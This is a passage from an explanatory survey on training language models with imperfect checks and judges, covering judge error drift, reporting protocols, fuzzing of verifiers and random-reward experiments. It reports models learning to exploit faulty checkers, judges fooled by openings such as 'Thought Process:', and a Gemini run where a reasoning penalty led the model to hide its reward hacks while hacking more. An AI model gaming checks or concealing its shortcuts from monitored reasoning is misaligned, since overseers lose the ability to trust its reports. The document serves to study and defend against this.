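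Developers can also stop training before the losses begin. Mahmoud and colleagues used only the model's own probabilities to decide when to stop. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability of those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score, whereas the weak judge's reward kept rising long after that peak. Developers can use the gap to detect when training with a weak judge has stopped improving how well the model meets the rubric. They can't use it to detect omissions in the rubric, because the responses used as a standard are based on the same criteria.

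## Measuring whether passing still means being right

In the medical rubric experiments, a growing share of the weak judge's new credits were mistakes as training went on. Testing the judge once, on the starting model's answers, would not have revealed this, because a check's error rate is measured on one set of answers and training changes those answers.

### How error rates drift

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without an answer key. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every right solution, its Youden's index J would fall from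 0.68 to 0.17.

Weaker models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. A stronger model is more likely to overlook a case early on and reason consistently from there, so its wrong solution looks correct.

Wrong rejections depend more on the problem. Judges tend to work out their own answer and compare, and on hard problems that answer is often wrong. From the same study, Gupta and Joshi report a rejection rate for right solutions of 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In GRPO, a question gives no training signal once every answer to it passes. As easy questions reach that point, the signal comes increasingly from hard ones, where the judge is least likely to recognise a right answer.

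Zhou and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any. Drift could be worse during training, which rewards whatever mistakes the judge misses. It could also be milder when the check has an answer key, though Gupta and Joshi treat drift in such checks as a hypothesis. The evidence from training runs is mixed. The arithmetic check that accepted near-misses was passing almost every wrong answer by step 50, but the original MBPP tests accepted about the same share of wrong programs throughout training. With majority voting, where the model supplies its own labels, the share of correct rewards in one run fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

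Measuring a check's accuracy before training still helps rule out bad checks. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Among good checks, accuracy is less useful for predicting how well the trained model will perform. xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

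### What to record during a run

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a protocol for reporting such experiments. Its most important items are a trusted grade recorded alongside the reward, and the check's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. The trusted grader can grade only some of the answers, and its grades do not have to affect training.

Suppose a model is right 40% of the time throughout a run, and the check accepts every right answer. The model gradually learns to write wrong answers that pass:

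| Step | Reward | Trusted accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | J | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 40% | 10% | 0.9 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 40% | 30% | 0.7 | 31% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 40% | 60% | 0.4 | 47% |
| 300 | 0.94 | 40% | 90% | 0.1 | 57% |

The reward is 0.4 plus 0.6 times the share of wrong answers accepted, so it doubles as the check accepts more wrong answers, although the model has learned nothing useful. The trusted accuracy shows that the model hasn't improved, and the error rates show why the reward rose anyway. If the reward had also stayed flat, the developer would have to look for a different cause, such as questions that are too hard. By step 300 the check hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so more training with it is unlikely to help.

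A fairly small sample is enough to detect a change this large. Of 200 graded answers, about 120 would be wrong. If the check accepted 10% of those, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points. But the answers should come from different questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of groups of eight answers in which the check's failures had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, eight answers to one question carry about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 answers to separate questions, so grading eight answers to each of 25 questions would be worth only about 42 independent grades. The developer also has to grade some rejected answers to find wrong rejections.

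The protocol also calls for pass@k alongside pass@1, because pass@1 can stay the same while accuracy on individual questions changes a lot. A model that is right 40% of the time on every question has a pass@8 of 98%. If it becomes always right on 40% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, its pass@1 is still 40%, but its pass@8 falls to 40%. Per-problem results would show which questions the model stopped getting right, as they did for majority voting.

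The check's settings can also greatly affect which answers pass. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on about half of them. Gupta and Joshi therefore ask researchers to report the version and settings of the training check, and to report the grader for the final evaluation separately. They also ask for both the best and the final checkpoint, since a run that peaks and then collapses looks successful if only the best checkpoint is reported.

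### Probing a check before training

Developers can find some faults in the check before training by trying to make it fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of awkward inputs. The procedure starts with tasks whose answers are known and alters the responses in specific ways, for example by giving two contradictory answers or leaving out the final answer. A loose and a strict version of the check then grade every response. If the loose version accepts a wrong response that the strict one rejects, the developer has found a fault to repair.

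Ray built faulty checks for three kinds of task. The mathematics check took the first number in the response as the final answer. The check for tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software, tested only whether the required fields were present. The programming check ran only the visible tests and also accepted a program that merely printed the expected text. On average, these checks accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of wrong responses, respectively, while the strict versions accepted none.

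Adding repairs one at a time showed which of them mattered most. These are the counts of wrong responses that still passed:

| Task | No repair | After successive repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | 28 with a marked final answer, still 28 with a test for contradictions, 0 with a tight numerical tolerance |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | 374 with the tool's name checked, 187 with the values checked, 124 with extra fields rejected, 62 with duplicates rejected, 0 with an exact format |
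| Programs | 55 of 100 | 26 with exact return values, 0 with hidden tests |

The order affects these counts, so the test for contradictions might have caught something if it had come first.

Ray also tried existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses, all of which contained the right value but did not mark it as the final answer. This is a fault only if the task requires a marked answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76 of the 100 test responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A third program, which validates structured data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them. A false positive rate of zero therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many responses the check could read.

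Ray tested whether rewards would steer a simple learner, which chose among fixed response templates, towards these faults. With the faulty mathematics check, the learner's reward reached 0.97, but only 17% of its responses were right by the strict version. With the strict check, its reward and the share of right responses were both 0.91. This confirms that feedback from a faulty check can steer a learner towards the check's faults, but Ray trained no language model and planted the faults. The strict checks scored perfectly on cases designed to expose the faults they repair, which is little evidence about faults that nobody thought of.

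Gupta and Joshi report that the audit of four configurations of mathematics checkers also found one checker that accepted off-by-one answers whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or larger. Single symbols and generic openings such as "Thought Process:" can fool model judges. They raised the rate at which Llama-3-70B accepted wrong answers to 80.6%, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. In a training run that used a judge with this weakness, 94% of the trained model's outputs became that opening alone.

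Repairing the faults found in one search may leave others. Fine-tuning a judge on the tokens that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses researchers had seen in training, but a new search found tokens that made the repaired judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. Sampling answers from the model that will be trained complements fuzzing by showing which faults the model already triggers. For the leaky MBPP tests, 16 samples per problem were enough to predict where training would reward wrong programs.

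### What random rewards reveal about a benchmark

Even when a trusted grade shows a gain in accuracy, the check may not be responsible, because accuracy might have risen anyway. The coin-flip rewards in *Spurious Rewards* had a J of 0, yet they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Each proposed explanation has since been tested.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can move a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, an update can raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012. The limit could therefore favour habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is reasoning in code, and Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* stresses that the use of code rose along with accuracy during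 training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) tested the clipping explanation by training the same model on random rewards with and without the limit. The limit affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than everything else did. Accuracy often improved without the limit and could fall with it, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. Without the limit, the model's answers also became more varied as accuracy rose, so a loss of variety is not a reliable sign of progress.

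If the model saw the test problems during its earlier training, random updates might bring out answers it has memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can complete many MATH-500 problems from their opening text, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete only 3.8% of them, which suggests contamination in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) compared correct rewards with coin flips, inverted rewards and wrong majority answers. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark, and that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

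*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the same effect inside the model and identifies layers that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

**Model strength.** Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models lose less from random rewards. If n of G answers are right, they calculate that a coin flip costs the right answers an average of

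n(G − n)/G

in advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are right, 3 when twelve are right and 0.9 when fifteen are right. But the formula is symmetric, so the loss is also 3 when only four are right. It also equals the entire push that correct rewards would have given the right answers. The formula can help to explain why training is smoother for strong models, but not where a gain comes from.

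Their experiments are better evidence. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much, although it may be contaminated too. Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination cannot explain the gains. The Llama result weakens that conclusion because, as they note, both the model's base and its teacher showed contamination on MATH-500.

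Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided the problem by using newly generated arithmetic questions. They took two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly after its developers switched to more selective data. Each version wrote a set of answers, and the researchers trained both versions on both sets with identical random rewards, 16 times each:

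| Answers written by | Version trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set. Answer quality cannot explain this, since both versions trained on the same answers. Mao and colleagues suggest that some random updates brought out abilities the later version already had but was not yet using.

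The prompt also affected the results. Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%.

These results show that random rewards can produce large gains without leaked questions, but not that they do so reliably. In the second row of the table, the run that reached 80.0% accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16 runs, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Choosing the best run by its test score also relies on the correct answers, which the random rewards did not use.

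A low starting score can make any reward look effective. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original paper, found a meaningless prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default Qwen prompt, without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least improve scores more than better prompting does.

The cause is still disputed, but the controls do not depend on which explanation is right. A developer can repeat the run with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, and credit the check only with the improvement beyond what those runs produce. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, that leaves 7.7 of the 29.1 points. The comparison needs several runs of each kind, a well-prompted untrained model, test questions newer than the model and a second model family. Using a second family is far from standard practice. Of the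 46 studies Gupta and Joshi count that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### When the measurement becomes part of the reward

A grade kept outside the reward is informative partly because training has not pushed the model to satisfy it. In Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) report a training run in which this separation failed because a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Developers read this reasoning to learn how a model reached its answer, so the penalty acted directly on one of their measurements.

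Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from the model's safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, though not necessarily the rise in hacking. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

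If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A count of suspicious words would have fallen by more than half, even though the model was hacking more.

To see why this can happen, suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, a genuine attempt at a hard question earns 0.3 on average, and mentioning a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.5. A shortcut the model mentions then earns 0.5, which is still more than a genuine attempt, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. The model gains most by no longer mentioning shortcuts, although the penalty was meant to favour genuine attempts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

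Anthropic has had similar accidents to Google's. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at the company.

A trusted grader that misses some wrong answers becomes less useful in the same way. Once its verdicts set the reward, training favours the wrong answers it accepts, and its score can rise without any gain in accuracy. An exact grader, such as a program that computes a sum, accepts no wrong answers, so the arithmetic experiments could safely train on trusted grades. A developer who trains on some of an approximate grader's grades needs a different grader to measure the result. Choosing a checkpoint by a grader's score favours such errors much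 less strongly than training does, but the final figure should still come from questions that weren't used to make the choice.

A grader kept out of the reward can still be fooled if it shares the training judge's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with reasoning models as judges in which the trained model's outputs also fooled the stronger judge reserved for evaluation. The same outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, which also relies on a model judge.
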